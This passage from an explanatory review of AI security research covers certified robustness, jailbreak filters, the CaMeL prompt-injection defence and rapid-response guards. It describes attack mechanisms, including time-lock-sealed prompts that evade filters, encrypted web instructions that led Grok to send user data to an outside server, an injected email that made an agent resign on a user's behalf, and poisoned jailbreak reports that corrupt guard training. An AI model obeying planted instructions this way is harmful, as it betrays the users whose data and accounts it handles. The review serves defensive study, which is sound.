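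Anthropic argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate Claude's activations than its final answer, but Keenan and colleagues cite research in which attackers kept activations looking normal. Both can be right if attackers need to see the activations to control them, because users of a closed model can't see them. Anyone can inspect the activations of an open-weight model, so a detector that reads them lacks this protection.

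### Is detecting easier than classifying?

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a sufficiently good detector would also solve the original problem of classifying altered inputs. Suppose a system either assigns an image to a category or rejects it as an attack. It correctly classifies every clean image, and for any change up to size ε it either gives the right category or rejects the image. The following procedure then correctly classifies any image that an attacker has changed by at most ε/2, without rejecting anything:

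1. Go through all the images within ε/2 of the one received.
2. Stop at the first one that the system accepts.
3. Return its category.

The search always succeeds, because the system accepts the clean original, which is within ε/2 of the altered image. Any accepted image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the system gives it the right category.

Researchers had struggled for years to build classifiers that resist even small changes, so a detector said to resist changes twice as large should be doubted. Tramèr checked more than a dozen published detectors and found that most of their claimed results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. He also proved the converse, that a robust classifier yields a robust detector at twice the distance, so the two problems are nearly the same apart from the computation they require.

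That computation may have to check about 10²⁹³¹ images for a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel and an ε of 8 brightness levels. The proof therefore leaves open the possibility of a fast detector where no fast classifier exists. It also concerns attacks within a fixed distance of a clean input, and there is no agreed measure of distance between a plain request and a jailbreak. A detector that catches only some attacks may still be useful, even if it falls well short of a robust classifier.

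### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter that screens every prompt to a language model has to use little computing power, so it is usually much smaller than the model behind it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for language models, which depends on this difference in computing power. For some models, an attacker can easily produce harmful prompts that no efficient filter, however it is trained, can distinguish from harmless ones.

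The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which seals a message so that opening it takes a set number of computing steps. Extra processors don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The attacker seals a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to open but the filter does not. To the filter, the sealed request looks like random material that harmless prompts may also contain. Ball and colleagues also describe a setting in which filtering the model's answers is infeasible.

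Both results depend on cryptographic assumptions. The first requires time-lock puzzles, which nobody can solve faster by skipping steps. Cryptographers have candidates that they consider secure, but no proof. The theorem also shows only that such models exist, so a given chatbot may not be one. For the attack to work, the model must be able to solve the puzzle and then follow the instructions inside, and many current chatbots couldn't do such a long calculation without running code. A defender could refuse all prompts with random-looking text, but that would also block harmless ones that contain encrypted files or passwords.

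Another response is to give the filter more computation. *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) describes a screening procedure that decodes suspicious text, cuts long prompts into overlapping pieces, checks each piece with a language model and combines the findings. On 400 jailbreaks of one known style, GPT-5.2 caught 59.6% when it judged each prompt in a single pass and 98% with the procedure. The procedure also wrongly flagged 2% of 200 harmless prompts written by a language model, and processing took up to three times as long. Shavit did not test an attacker who optimises against the procedure, and one who knew its limits could choose a puzzle that takes slightly longer to solve than the procedure allows.

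Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe and that its judgement has to be part of the model itself. The probe in the newer Constitutional Classifiers partly does this, because it reads the activations of the model it protects. If the model has solved the puzzle and recovered a harmful request, the probe may detect the request without having to solve the puzzle itself. The theorem on outside filters doesn't rule this out, but detection isn't guaranteed, because the probe was trained on examples of harm and a new attack may produce activations that resemble none of them.

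## Can a guarantee cover attacks nobody has thought of?

A proof can rule out every attack in a stated set, including attacks nobody has invented yet, while a test can only show that particular attacks fail. The proof covers changes to the input, however the attacker finds them. In the two-model example, model 1's score cannot fall below 0.44 if no input moves by more than 0.06. The proof doesn't apply if an attacker lowers the first input by 0.6, because that change is outside the set.

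For classifiers, researchers usually define the set of attacks a guarantee covers by how much an attacker may change the input. For agents, they limit what the system can do after it has read untrusted text.

### A vote among noisy copies

Anyone can check model 1 by hand, but a neural network with millions of weights is far too complicated for that. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got around this by taking a vote. Their method classifies a photograph as follows:

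1. Make many copies of the photograph and add random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Return the category that comes up most often.

Let p be the probability that the network puts a noisy copy in the winning category. With two categories, the result of the vote cannot change if the attacker moves the photograph by a Euclidean distance of less than

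R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The noisy copies of the original photograph and those of the altered one form two overlapping clouds, so a short move cannot change many votes. Cohen and colleagues calculated the limit by considering every possible network that gives the winner at least a share p of the votes on the original. The one that loses votes fastest has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. After a move of length d, the winner's share in that network is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ reverses Φ⁻¹. In the example, the share falls from 90% to 75% after a move of 0.3, to 53% after 0.6, and to 50% after 0.64. No real network that starts with that share can lose votes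 faster, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's weights.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can extend the radius using the vote alone. For any larger change to the input, some network would produce the same vote on the original input but a different winner on the changed one. The real network might still classify the changed input correctly, but the proof can't guarantee it.

In practice, p has to be estimated from a sample. If 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies come out as "cat", p is at least 90% with 99.9% confidence, so there is up to a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is wrong. Certifying one photograph this way took 110 seconds, while classifying it without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still lists the number of samples as a difficulty.

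### How much researchers can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that a classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that no change within a given radius will alter the label. The table shows results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Method | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered photographs (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67 | 49 |
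| Smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 57 | 37 |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 3.0 | 44 | 12 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Larger radii need more noise, which also hides what is in the picture, so accuracy on unaltered photographs falls too.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a guarantee that doesn't use noise. The network is built so that its output can never change by more than its input does. With two categories separated at a score of zero, a photograph that scores 0.3 keeps its category under any change smaller than 0.3. This guarantee is certain and needs no sampling, but the constraint makes the network less accurate. LipNeXt has up to two billion weights and certifies more photographs than earlier networks of its kind, but at a radius of 1 it still certifies fewer than smoothing did in 2019. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast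 Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a version of smoothing that certifies more photographs than the standard method and is almost ten times as fast.

Results are much better on small photographs in ten categories. With extra computer-generated training images, LipNeXt classified 92.7% of unaltered photographs correctly and certified 81.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. But these radii are small even by the standards of research on invisible changes. Mądry and colleagues let each colour value in such photographs change by up to 8 brightness levels, and changing every value by that much moves a photograph a distance of about 1.74.

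### Stickers, shifts and wrong answers

A move of length 1 can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of their three colour values by half the full range moves the photograph by about 43, far beyond the limit of 1.

Changes that a person would hardly notice can be just as far outside the certified range. If a photograph contains a sharp edge between black and white, 224 pixels high, and the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, the edge alone accounts for a distance of about 26. A slight rotation has a similar effect. Researchers have extended smoothing to rotations and other geometric changes, but each certificate still covers only a stated set of changes, so a certificate against rotation does not cover stickers.

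Certificates for intrusion detectors have the same limit. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a detector built on a language model. The certificates cover limited changes to a flow's measurements, not new families of attack. The detector withstood more of the test attacks than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points on one collection of traffic, though the two figures don't count quite the same samples. Zaro's exact search had proved similar guarantees for tree-based detectors, which still missed many attacks from unfamiliar families.

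A certificate also does not show that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people may overlook this because the word "certified" suggests security. If a sticker makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit, and the classifier gives that same answer for 90% of the noisy copies, the certificate guarantees that the wrong answer will not change within a distance of 0.64. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input would get a certificate for every input. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, so they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

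### Limiting what planted text can cause

Smoothing is hard to apply to prompt injection because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between a harmless document and one with a planted instruction. Agent designers can instead assume that an attacker fully controls any model that reads planted text, and restrict what that model can then do.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to build an agent on this principle.

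| Pattern | Example | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A chatbot picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | An assistant decides to read the calendar and email the boss before it opens the calendar | Change the body of the email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice | Get a file wrongly counted as an invoice |
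| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text and fills in values | Supply a false value |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | A chatbot turns a customer's request into a database search and deletes the request before replying | Influence the search |

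All six work by making the agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend designing agents for particular jobs.

### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL is a code-then-execute system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison had proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023, and Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL fixes a flaw in it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to get Bob's address from the latest email and remind him about a meeting. CaMeL proceeds as follows:

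1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program with three steps: fetch the latest email, extract an address from it and send a reminder to that address. The planning model never sees the email.
2. An interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and stores it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns something in the form of an email address.
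4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the email, so it is untrusted too.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients and this address is unknown, the interpreter asks the user for approval.

Suppose the email contains a planted instruction to delete the user's calendar. The instruction has no effect, however it is worded, because the program has no step that deletes anything and the model that reads the email cannot add one. Even if an attacker took over that model with a new technique, it could still only return an address. That address might be the attacker's own, which is the flaw in the dual-LLM pattern and the reason for the check in step 5.

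The fixed plan is enough to stop many attacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined 144 combinations of task and attack from the banking part of AgentDojo. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that a normal plan for the user's task would never include.

### An attack that came later

CaMeL has since faced an attack that was not available to its designers when they built it. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted text that contained no instructions but imitated trusted information, such as the name of an email's sender. The agent therefore still did the user's task but relied on false facts.

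The researchers added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and tested several defences on an agent using GPT-5.2. One defence, Progent, restricts an agent's actions with written policies. Another uses random field names to make trusted records harder to imitate. The table shows some of the results in percent.

| Defence | User tasks completed without an attack | Success rate of the false-data attacks |
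|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 49.1 |
| Random field names | 83.3 | 28.7 |
| Progent | 81.4 | 22.2 |
| CaMeL, strictest setting | 36.5 | 0 |

A guard model trained to recognise prompt injection flagged none of the 108 attacks. CaMeL's strictest setting stopped all of them because its checks depend on where data came from rather than on what an attack looks like.

With CaMeL's policies off, leaving only the fixed plan, 25.0% of the attacks succeeded because the second model extracted false values and the program used them. With the normal policies on, 23.1% still succeeded. Choi and colleagues traced this to a programming error that dropped the "untrusted" tag when the second model extracted a value. CaMeL would have caught those values if the software had followed its design.

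### False content, bad permissions and leaks

Even when the tags work, an attacker can put false content where the plan allows untrusted content. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss, planted text in the calendar can make that schedule wrong, even though the assistant sends the right kind of message to the right person.

Some requests require the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attack replaces the file's contents with a different payment. A system that tracks only where data came from must either block every payment based on the file or allow the false one. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case.

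CaMeL also treats everything the user enters as trusted, including text pasted from a website that contains an instruction the user hasn't noticed. It does not protect against a user who asks for something harmful, so the developer still needs defences against jailbreaks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt among the gaps to close before companies can rely on the system.

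Somebody has to write the policies, and if they permit an action by mistake, the system will allow it. Willison worries about leaving this to ordinary users, and about people who get so many approval requests that they agree to everything. Permissions can even help an attacker. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by the security researcher Ariel Fogel, who described attacks that became easier because the commands they needed were already on an approved list.

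Information can also leak through a side channel, meaning some effect of a program other than its intended output. Suppose a program sends a harmless message only if the user's bank balance is above a certain amount. Anyone who sees whether the message arrives learns something about the balance, even though the message doesn't mention it. CaMeL blocks the simple version of this leak, but Garby and colleagues found a version it doesn't block, in which the balance determines whether the program changes a variable. CaMeL updates the variable's tag only if the change happens, so when the program skips the change, the variable is still tagged as public even though its value now depends on the balance.

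CaMeL has another leak in the way it retries a failed program. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about secret data, and the retries happen outside the part of the system that tracks such data. One answer may be harmless, but the answers to 20 well-chosen questions are enough to identify one account balance among a million possible values.

### When protected agents work together

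CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and it can fail when several protected agents pass text to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL. One searched a database of job applicants, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database.

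The first two plans ran correctly. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treats every request as trusted. That model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own rules.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL had passed from one agent to another. However, multi-CaMeL extends the original interpreter and inherits its tracking errors, so the software may still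 fall short of the guarantee.

Garby and colleagues tried to remove such errors by proving that the software is correct. They designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label. They then verified the language's rules and the interpreter that runs them using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The guarantee still depends on developers labeling data sources correctly and checking the labels before every sensitive action.

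Their agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, both on a task that involved making whatever payment a file specified. Randori could do that task only because its planning model is allowed to declare chosen data trusted before anything reads it. Removing this option blocked the attack but lowered the share of tasks completed from 75% to 62.5% on one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% on another. The option makes the agent more useful by giving up part of the guarantee, though reviewers can see in the program where that happened.

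### The tasks an agent can no longer do

In Choi and colleagues' test, the agent failed more than half the tasks it could otherwise complete when CaMeL was on its strictest setting. They had extended the policies to cover the final answer shown to the user, which may have blocked some more tasks. But Garby and colleagues also found a large drop on the banking tasks, where CaMeL completed 66.7% with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. That test had only 16 different tasks, so both figures have wide margins of error.

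Better software may not recover all of the tasks lost to security policies. TypeGuard, a similar system from another group, completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 with policies. TypeGuard's developers point out that many of the tasks require sending data where no secure policy would allow it.

Even without policies, CaMeL's fixed plan reduces the number of tasks that agents complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures came from having to write the plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds that it needs a second one can fetch it, whereas CaMeL can do so only if the planning model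 allowed for that possibility. CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters because it has to write longer programs, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

The loss in usefulness depends on the agent's design as well as its tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, an agent that can selectively hide untrusted data from its planning model. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Its extra mechanisms reduced usefulness by only 6.3%, though this was measured with the policy checks off.

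Counting completed tasks may also be the wrong way to judge these systems, because a person can approve an action that the policy would otherwise block. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how much an agent can do without asking for approval. A company could accept a few approvals a day for bank transfers, but an assistant that asked before every email would save little time.

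Whether the guarantee is worth the loss depends on the job and on the attacks a company expects. In Choi and colleagues' test, AgentDojo's standard injections succeeded against GPT-5.2 only 0.2% of the time without any added defence. If those were the only attacks, using CaMeL would mean giving up many tasks for almost no benefit. CaMeL is much easier to justify against the false-data attacks, at least for an agent that can move money or read medical records. A chatbot that only looks up orders can use the action-selector pattern and lose very little, because it never needs to change its plan.

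## How fast can a defence learn from the first sighting of an attack?

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) found in *Rapid Response* that a guard model can learn to block nearly all jailbreaks of one kind after seeing a single example. They proposed learning quickly from new attacks as an alternative to building a defence that withstands everything from the start, because attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. A developer who takes this approach accepts that some new attacks will succeed and tries to stop them quickly.

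A full response has seven steps:

1. Notice that an attack has succeeded.
2. Report it to the people who maintain the defence.
3. Reproduce it, to confirm that it works and see what makes it work.
4. Generate variants, so that the defence learns more than one exact prompt.
5. Update the guard or the model on those variants.
6. Test the update on harmless inputs for false positives.
7. Deploy it to every copy in use.

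Suppose an attack would succeed r times a day for H days if nobody responded. If an update arrives after T days and leaves a fraction q of the attempts working, the total number of successes is

r[T + q(H − T)].

Suppose an attack would succeed ten times a day for 100 days, and an update to the guard would stop 14 of every 15 of those attempts. If the developer takes 20 days to notice the attack and one more day to repair the guard, the attack succeeds about 263 times instead of 1,000. An instant repair would reduce this only to about 253. Noticing the attack after five days, with the same one-day repair, would reduce it to about 123. Most research on rapid response concerns steps 4 to 6, which may already be the fastest part of the process.

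### One example and a thousand variants

Peng and colleagues tested their idea on six published jailbreak strategies. One encodes the request in a cipher, and another leads up to it over several turns of conversation. For each strategy, they gave a language model a successful jailbreak and had it write 1,000 variants that copied the technique but asked for other harmful things. They then trained a guard model, Llama Guard 2, on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts, and set the guard model's threshold so that it refused about as many of the training prompts as before.

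The tests covered new requests that used the same strategies, and altered versions of each strategy. For example, the guard had trained on cipher attacks that used two simple codes, and the altered version used Morse code. Given one example of each strategy, the guard reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% for the original strategies and 93.6% for the altered ones, averaged over three protected models.

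A jailbreak that used to work half the time would then work 0.2% of the time, or 3.2% if the attacker altered it. With 100 independent attempts, an attacker would still have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once with the altered version. The update would stop people who casually copy the jailbreak, but not an attacker willing to keep changing it.

When the researchers trained the guard on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests, compared with 1.3% after training on 1,000 variants per strategy. They also tried four other ways of using the variants. In one, a language model wrote search patterns, much like antivirus signatures, that matched the text of known jailbreaks. These patterns worked well on the original strategies, reducing attack success more than 15-fold from one example, but lost much more of their effect on altered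 versions than the retrained guard did.

Some of the variants were poor, including one that was supposed to ask for a weapon but asked how to build a neighbourhood emergency alarm. A guard trained to treat such prompts as attacks may start refusing harmless ones. The retrained guard refused only slightly more ordinary prompts than before, but the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection, and Peng and colleagues suspect that this helped keep refusals low. They also assumed that each successful jailbreak would be recognised afterwards, so their experiment did not test that first step.

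### Guards that keep learning

Later systems try to automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* starts with a test of an existing guard, LlamaGuard, which blocked 72% of 100 harmful requests written in plain English. When the researchers disguised the same requests in three different ways, LlamaGuard blocked 50%, 20% and 12% of them, depending on the disguise. The paper's summary compares the 12% with LlamaGuard's reported accuracy of 95%, but the 72% is a fairer comparison because it comes from the same requests.

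The system's own guard is a small language model that uses the Mahalanobis distance to flag prompts with unusual internal activations. It then trains on each flagged prompt. It flagged about 95% of 1,050 jailbreaks produced by ten methods and, judging by its reported precision, about 33 of 954 undisguised prompts. The guard reached its best detection rate on a new method after a median of two prompts, though some methods took up to 38. Each update took 0.6 seconds, and performance on ordinary prompts hardly changed.

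However, the researchers updated the guard only on jailbreaks it had correctly flagged. They left out the jailbreaks it had missed. They also left out undisguised prompts it had flagged by mistake, which a deployed system might have learned to block. When they trained one guard on all ten methods in turn, they tested it on each method straight after training it on that method. It scored 100% every time, but these tests don't show whether it still recognised the first method after learning the tenth.

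In *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025) describe a system that learns from new prompts without retraining. It stores the model's activations for past attacks and harmless prompts, and compares each new prompt with the most similar ones. One language model then drafts a response, a second checks it, and the system adds the result to its memory. They compare this to an immune system remembering an infection. The system's average score over six attacks ranged from 74% to 94% across five models. On Llama 3 8B, it caught 98% of the jailbreaks made by one optimisation program but only 32% of requests translated into Zulu.

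The memory may contribute little to detection overall. When Leng and colleagues removed the comparison with stored activations and used only the two language models, average detection on Llama 2 7B was 71%, compared with 70% for the full system. The memory improved detection of some attacks but reduced it for others. For example, detection of requests encoded in Base64 was 88% without the memory and 60% with it.

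*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also gathers attacks from the web. It searches for jailbreak collections and research papers, stores the prompts and summarises each paper's technique. An input check compares new prompts with this material, and an output check looks for answers that resemble those of a jailbroken model. If the output check catches an attack that the input check missed, the system adds the prompt to its collection.

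With a full collection, the system detected 93.9% of more than 1,400 jailbreaks aimed at one model and wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0% and wrongly flagged 0.1%. In another test, the system started with an empty collection and learned only from its own output check. Its detection rate at the input rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. But the input check alone took 6.8 seconds and cost about $0.006 per prompt, or $6,000 a day for a chatbot that receives a million prompts a day.

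| System | What an update changes | How quickly it learned | What it found hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | The guard's weights | One example per strategy, with 1,000 variants | Altered versions of a strategy |
| *AdaptiveGuard* | A small part of the guard's weights | A median of two prompts | Base64 and Zulu |
| Leng and colleagues | A store of activations | Detection kept improving over ten rounds of attack | Zulu |
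| Chang and colleagues | A store of prompts, answers and summaries | About 90 prompts to reach 80% | Jailbreaks that another model keeps rewriting |

### Attacks that really came later

None of these four tests used attacks that appeared after the researchers had built the defence. Peng and colleagues altered existing strategies themselves. *AdaptiveGuard* presented ten older methods in simulated "waves", and Leng and colleagues used six published ones. Chang and colleagues stored papers dated up to August 2025, but several attacks they tested date from 2023. Their collection already included papers on those attacks and prompts made with some of them, so their 93.9% mostly measures detection of known attacks. On the five levels of novelty, most attacks in these tests were at best new inputs or new methods.

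A stricter test would fix the defence on a certain date and use only later attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides data for this. It draws on archived copies of a website that listed current jailbreaks, so researchers can update a detector as a real operator would have and test it on later prompts. The harmless prompts in the collection also change over time, which matters because a detector may start to raise false alarms even if the attacks stay the same. According to the paper, most other collections have no dates, which may be why so few researchers test defences this way.

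### Finding attacks before outsiders do

A developer can discover an attack before it harms a user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack its browser agent, a program that reads web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf. The attacking model writes text to plant in a page or email. A simulator runs the agent on that text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacking model uses to revise the text. It repeats this several times before settling on an attack. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for successful attacks.

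In one attack that OpenAI found, an email in the user's inbox told the company's AI agent to write a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. Some of the attacks took dozens of steps, and OpenAI says that some used strategies that had not appeared in its tests with human attackers or in outside reports. The company trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all users.

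OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders in finding attacks because its attacking model can read reasoning that the company hides from users. But the search protects users only if it finds the attacks that outsiders would have found. OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen.

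OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also advised organisations that month to focus on limiting the damage from these attacks rather than eliminating them, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*.

### Paying for reports and handling them

Developers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report attacks. Anthropic, for example, has run contests for jailbreaks of its classifiers. Mozilla's 0DIN programme, started in 2024, pays for reports of flaws in models from a range of companies. Peng and colleagues expect bounties to make it more likely that developers learn of a jailbreak in time. But if criminals work differently from the people who claim the payments, developers will mainly learn of attacks that criminals weren't going to use.

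Someone who discovers an attack also needs somewhere to report it. In ordinary software, a researcher usually tells the vendor privately and publishes after the vendor has had time to write a patch. Many attacks on models don't fit this process. Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, for instance, and a technique that works on several companies' models has no single vendor to notify. Publishing the details would help other defenders train their models against the attack, but it would also let anyone copy it. The developer may not have a complete fix to release first.

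### Eleven weeks without a repair

A case from August 2026 shows how these arrangements can fail. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, describes an attack on xAI's chatbot Grok in which an attacker puts encrypted instructions in a web page. If a user asks Grok to summarise the page, Grok runs code to decrypt the instructions and then follows them. In the company's demonstration, Grok sent the user's name, approximate location and conversation history to an outside server without warning them.

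SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) explains that the filters only classify text and don't run code, so they couldn't recognise the instructions. The instructions looked like random characters until they were decrypted, when they appeared as the output of code the model had just run, which it treated as more reliable than text from a web page. The attack resembles the sealed prompts in Ball and colleagues' theorem, but these filters lacked the ability to run code rather than the time to solve a long puzzle.

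Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI on 3 June. Adversa AI says xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a repair, and did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, eleven weeks after the report. Adversa AI published a description of it the next day but left out the working text. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, also lists the flaw as unpatched.

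A related attack made Google's Gemini produce content that it normally refuses to write. Because of the rule on jailbreaks, Adversa AI did not report it to Google, but the attack's success rate had still dropped sharply by August. Google may have updated its filters, its model or both, but Adversa AI could not tell which.

Retraining a filter would probably not have been enough to protect Grok. A thousand encrypted variants have little in common except that they look random, so a filter trained on them might learn to block all encrypted text, including harmless files. Adversa AI instead recommends controls on what the agent does, such as requiring approval before an agent that has read untrusted text contacts a new address. The company sells a product that applies such controls, but its advice agrees with the reasoning behind CaMeL.

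### Does AI speed up discovery or repair more?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that finding flaws has sped up more reliably than fixing them. In ordinary software, attackers usually start exploiting a flaw within days of its disclosure, while patching often takes months. But these two figures come from different sources, and neither isolates the effect of AI, so they are a rough guide at best.

Developers of learned models should be able to respond faster than that. Much of the delay in ordinary software comes from owners who don't install patches, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can update it for everybody at once. Retraining a small guard takes minutes. Anthropic's new classifier against the Fable 5 bypass shows that a company can develop a targeted response when it makes this a priority. In the Grok case, the company had a report for eleven weeks without fixing the problem,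 and faster retraining would not have changed that.

Better models help both sides search for attacks. OpenAI expects its automated attacker to improve as the underlying models do, and outside attackers should benefit too. It is less clear whether better models also improve the repair. When Peng and colleagues used their strongest model instead of their weakest to write attack variants, successful attacks fell by about 40%, though the decline was not steady from one model to the next. Writing more variants had a much larger effect. The experiment used models from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

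### First victims and silent attacks

Even a perfect response to a new attack comes too late for the first victim. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend relying on rapid response only where a single failure does limited harm, or where an attacker needs many exchanges with the model to do serious damage. It is suitable when a chatbot might be tricked into swearing, but much less so when an agent can transfer a company's money or when one complete answer could help someone build a weapon. In the latter two cases, the defence has to stop the first attempt or limit what it can achieve.

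A response also can't begin until somebody notices the attack. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot for a harmful purpose has no reason to report it, and the victim of a prompt injection may see only a normal summary of a web page. Automatic feedback doesn't remove this problem, because it depends on another detector. Chang and colleagues ran a separate test using only jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. The input check missed 13.7% of them, and the output check caught 15.9% of those misses. The system could not have learned from the other 84%.

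The attacks a detector misses may be the ones that differ most from those it was trained on. A system that learns only from the attacks it catches could therefore get better at detecting familiar kinds, and its measured detection rate could rise, while it kept missing the others. Random checks of conversations that no detector flagged would help, but people would have to read many ordinary conversations to find a rare attack.

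### When the reports are poisoned

Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how the response worked might design attacks to exploit it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) designed such an attack in *Rapid Poison*. They submitted working jailbreaks that also contained a prompt injection aimed at the model that writes the variants. That model then produced the examples the attacker wanted, and the process labelled them all as harmful and trained the guard on them. An attacker may not need to file a report, because a jailbreak caught by the developer's own monitoring can also enter the process.

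In the experiments, 18 poisoned jailbreaks among 900 were enough to control up to 1% of the guard's 6,000 training examples. One kind of poisoning could make the guard falsely flag every multiple-choice question, or 98% of questions about professional law, while it flagged few questions on most other subjects. A company might not notice these false alarms until the affected users complained.

The other kind made the guard miss up to 96% of harmful requests that mentioned a topic the attacker had chosen. This is surprising because the attacker could add only examples labelled as harmful. Huang and colleagues think the guard learned to treat the topic as a sign of safety, since it appeared in harmless text but never in the poisoned examples.

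They tried two defences. A language model that inspected each submission missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the rest. Replacing the model that wrote the variants with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, cut false alarms on law questions from 98% to zero. But the planted instructions were fixed and written by hand, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always defeated Meta SecAlign.

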